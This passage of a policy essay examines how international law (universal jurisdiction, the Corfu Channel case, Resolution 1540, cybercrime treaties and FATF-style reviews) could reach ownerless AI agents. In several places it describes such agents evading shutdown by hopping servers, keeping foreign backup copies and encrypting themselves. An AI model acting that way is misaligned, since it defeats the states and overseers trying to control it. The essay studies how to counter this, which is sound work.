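Attempts to extend universal jurisdiction to crimes on land have run into resistance. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judge accused him of giving speeches in 1998 that incited the killing of Tutsis. Yerodia was not Belgian or in Belgium, and he had given the speeches in Congo. Congo took Belgium to the International Court of Justice.

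In February 2002 the court ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant because a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in other countries' courts. It did not rule on whether Belgium could claim universal jurisdiction, since Congo had dropped that argument, but the judges disagreed about it in separate opinions. The court's president, Gilbert Guillaume, wrote that piracy was the only true case of universal jurisdiction under customary law. Three other judges thought international law did not forbid states from claiming it for the gravest crimes. In *The Piracy Analogy*, Kontorovich calls piracy a "hollow foundation" for such claims.

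An AI agent has no immunity, but a hidden owner who held high office might. If judges cannot agree about universal jurisdiction over incitement to mass killing, they are unlikely to accept it for breaches of a limit on delegation. No court can try an ownerless agent, so investigators would gain more from the other half of piracy law, the power to seize the ship.

### The duty of the state that has the server

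Every state already has some duty to prevent harm from its territory. The leading case, Corfu Channel, began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court based this partly on a general rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

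The case is encouraging for victims of ownerless agents because Britain won without identifying the culprit. A government would have to show several things to use the rule against an agent.

Making states police an AI agent first requires working out which state can act. Suppose an agent runs on a machine in the Netherlands, rented out by a company registered in Britain, and has a backup copy in Singapore. The Netherlands has jurisdiction over the building and could have the machine switched off. Britain could fine the company but might need Dutch help to reach the machine, and neither country could remove the copy in Singapore. On a decentralised compute network, the machine's owner may be the only one who knows which country it is in.

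The host state would also have to know about the agent. The court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters, and instead inferred this from other evidence, such as Albania's close watch on the channel. An accusing government could inform the host state by sending it the server's address. But if the notice takes 30 days to reach the hosting company and the agent changes servers every ten, the agent will have moved three times by then.

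Finally, hosting the agent would have to violate another state's rights. The case would be strong if the agent shut down a foreign hospital, but very weak for the newsletter agent, because a country that never accepted a limit on delegation does no legal wrong by letting software publish newsletters. The duty therefore cannot extend an agreement's rules to states that never joined it.

States also disagree about how far the duty applies online. A 2015 report by a UN group of government experts recommended that states not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but only as a voluntary norm. Russia's tolerance of ransomware developers suggests that such a norm achieves little when a government is unwilling to follow it.

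One state's failure to police its territory does not entitle another state to do it instead. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The court ruled that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. It also ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in compensation, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

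### Resolution 1540

A duty that begins only once a state knows about a threat comes late if the threat is a nuclear weapon. By the early 2000s, manufacturers, shippers and brokers were supplying more and more goods and knowledge for weapons of mass destruction. Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* adds that the weapons treaties were a patchwork with different members and rules. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which imposes three main duties on every state:

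1. It must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.
2. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does.
3. It must control the weapons and related materials on its territory. This includes keeping account of them, guarding them, policing its borders, and checking exports and the people who will use them.

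No state had to sign the resolution. UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so they consented in advance, even to decisions they could not foresee. The resolution therefore binds states that never joined the separate treaties on these weapons, and it applies to terrorists through those states' criminal law.

The resolution is also easier for governments to accept than a disarmament treaty, because it forbids private arsenals without requiring any state to give up its own. A similar rule could ban ownerless agents. It would be much easier to agree on than a limit on how much work states delegate to AI, but it would leave states free to delegate as much as they choose.

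#### The Council as legislator

Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how the five permanent members debated an American draft among themselves for months before showing it to the ten elected members. The vote was unanimous, but some governments objected to the method. The Council had usually ordered measures against a particular country or in a particular crisis. In this resolution, it told all states to pass laws on a general subject, with no end date.

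In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Stefan Talmon regarded general and abstract obligations as the mark of legislation, and Resolution 1540 imposes such obligations. India and others objected that a body of 15 states, five of them with vetoes, was making law for the rest of the world without the negotiation and ratification that a treaty requires. Talmon concluded that the Council may legislate, but only to address a threat to peace and only through proportionate measures.

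The objection is practical as well as principled. The Council depends on governments' police and customs officers, and governments that had no say in a rule may comply slowly or only on paper.

#### What implementation looks like

A committee of the Security Council's members, with a group of experts, monitors how states carry out Resolution 1540. States send the committee reports on their laws, and the experts compare those laws with a list of required measures. The committee can ask for more information or arrange training, but it cannot punish anyone.

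The resolution asked for reports within six months. By 2022, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one, but some had taken well over a decade. A report may say only that a law exists, which does not show that border guards can recognise a suspicious chemical or that prosecutors have ever used the law.

The committee has had trouble doing even this much. At a Council meeting summarised by the United Nations (2025), speakers called for an end to a political deadlock over the committee's programme of work and for experts to be appointed to vacant posts. The absence of nuclear attacks by terrorists since 2004 is weak evidence of how well the resolution works, because there were none before 2004 either.

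#### An AI version

In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini argues that Resolution 1540 is inadequate for AI-enabled weapons because it does not cover intangible technology with both civilian and military uses. The paper is about weapons rather than delegation, but a resolution on ownerless agents would have the same problem.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity that does not act under a state's lawful authority. A court might accept that an agent is an "entity", and drafters could remove the doubt by naming ownerless agents. Deciding what states would have to control is much harder.

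| Duty in Resolution 1540 | Possible duty for ownerless agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give non-state actors no support | Do not fund or shelter such agents | A state can claim that it did not know |
| Outlaw private weapons | Outlaw releasing an agent without an answerable owner | Police may never find whoever released it |
| Account for and guard materials | Keep records of who rents processors and servers | Agents can use false identities |
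| Control exports | License exports of chips or models | Anyone can copy a model that is already public |

Weapons controls work best on things like highly enriched uranium, which only large facilities can produce and which inspectors can weigh. A downloadable model is harder to control because people can copy it at almost no cost, and the person they copy it from still has it. Advanced chips are closer to uranium, because few companies make them and they have to be physically moved across borders. But a resolution meant to reach the newsletter agent would also have to cover hosting and inference, which would mean regulating a large part of the ordinary internet.

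The legal objection would also be stronger than it was in 2004. A terrorist's nuclear weapon clearly threatens international peace. Agents that attack power stations might too, so the Council could plausibly act against them. But it could hardly claim that automated newsletters threaten international peace, even if thousands of them were weakening an agreement on delegation.

No draft of such a resolution appears to have come before the Council. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a more modest step, a joint statement on AI and international security that Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025. In it, they recognise AI's potential and the risks of using it irresponsibly. The statement is not binding, and France was the only one of the five states with a veto to join it.

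### Treaties on cybercrime

States willing to help still need a procedure for doing so. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to outlaw hacking, computer fraud and similar acts. It also lets one party ask another to preserve data on a server before somebody deletes it, and requires each party to keep a contact point open day and night.

The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, and another 13 states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia and China are not parties. A fraud bot can therefore run in many countries outside the convention, although many of them have slow connections or few machines to rent.

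The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to cover the whole world. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

The UN convention against cybercrime may not bind any state for some time, because 37 more states have to ratify it first. *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank), listed 81 signatories by September 2026 but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The signatories include Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but not the United States. Signing commits a state to much less than ratifying.

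The first three ratifications also show how states can join a treaty and keep much of their freedom. All three states rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same. Azerbaijan will treat damage to computer data as a crime only if it causes serious harm, so an agent that did a little damage to each of many victims might fall outside its criminal law.

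Both treaties would help more against ownerless agents than the piracy rules, because data and money can be useful even when there is no one to prosecute. A preserved copy of a server might contain the agent's instructions, the addresses of its other copies and traces of whoever launched it. If the agent encrypts everything inside a secure enclave, the copy may be unreadable, but payment records would still show who rented the machine.

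The main limit is that states help one another with crimes, and breaching an AI agreement may not be a crime. The UN convention provides for sharing electronic evidence about serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If a country punished illegal delegation only with a fine, its police could not use this part of the convention to request a newsletter agent's data. The country could raise the maximum sentence to four years to qualify, but that would also threaten ordinary publishers with prison, and a government that had never restricted delegation might still refuse to help.

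### Reviews and the grey list

Some of the strongest pressure on states comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards are not a treaty. The FATF, which wrote the travel rule for cryptocurrency payments, has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

Experts from other countries review each one in turn. They grade its laws against 40 recommendations and judge whether the laws work, for instance whether the authorities investigate laundering and confiscate money. A country with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan. The worst cases, which have long included North Korea and Iran, go on a separate "black list", and members are asked to take special precautions against them.

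The FATF cannot fine a country, but banks may ask more questions about payments from a country on its lists or stop doing business there. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Many governments have changed their laws to get off the grey list.

Results come more slowly when the subject is new. Five years after the FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency companies, it found that 97 of the 130 jurisdictions it had assessed complied only partly or not at all. Critics of the reviews also say governments learn to pass the laws assessors look for without enforcing them. The separate grades for effectiveness are meant to address this problem.

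*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a comparable system for AI. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions that enforce its standards, and participating states would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Like the FATF, the organisation would judge governments and leave them to deal with companies. The import ban would do little against an agent that delivers its product by email, so states would need to block its payments instead.

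Under such a system, reviewers looking at ownerless agents could check whether hosting companies in the country know who their customers are, how quickly a machine goes offline after a foreign request, and whether anybody has ever tested this. They would learn more by renting a server under a false name and seeing what happens than by reading the law.

A rough calculation shows why the threat could work on most governments. In the earlier example, ownerless agents needed about 2,600 processors to do a quarter of the million monthly writing jobs. If each processor rented for $60 a day, a country that hosted all of them would earn about $57 million a year. If that country's GDP were $10 billion, a loss of foreign capital equal to 7.6 per cent of GDP would be $760 million. Losing foreign capital is not the same as losing income, but few finance ministers would risk a loss that large to keep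 $57 million in rent.

Reviews put less pressure on a country that is already cut off from Western banks. North Korea has little foreign capital left to lose and earns money from cybercrime. Such a government might host agents for the rent or to undermine an agreement among its rivals. It would still need chips, electricity and connections to other networks, all of which other states could restrict. Reviews put no pressure on the agents themselves, so the effect of reviews depends on whether the remaining havens have enough machines to matter.
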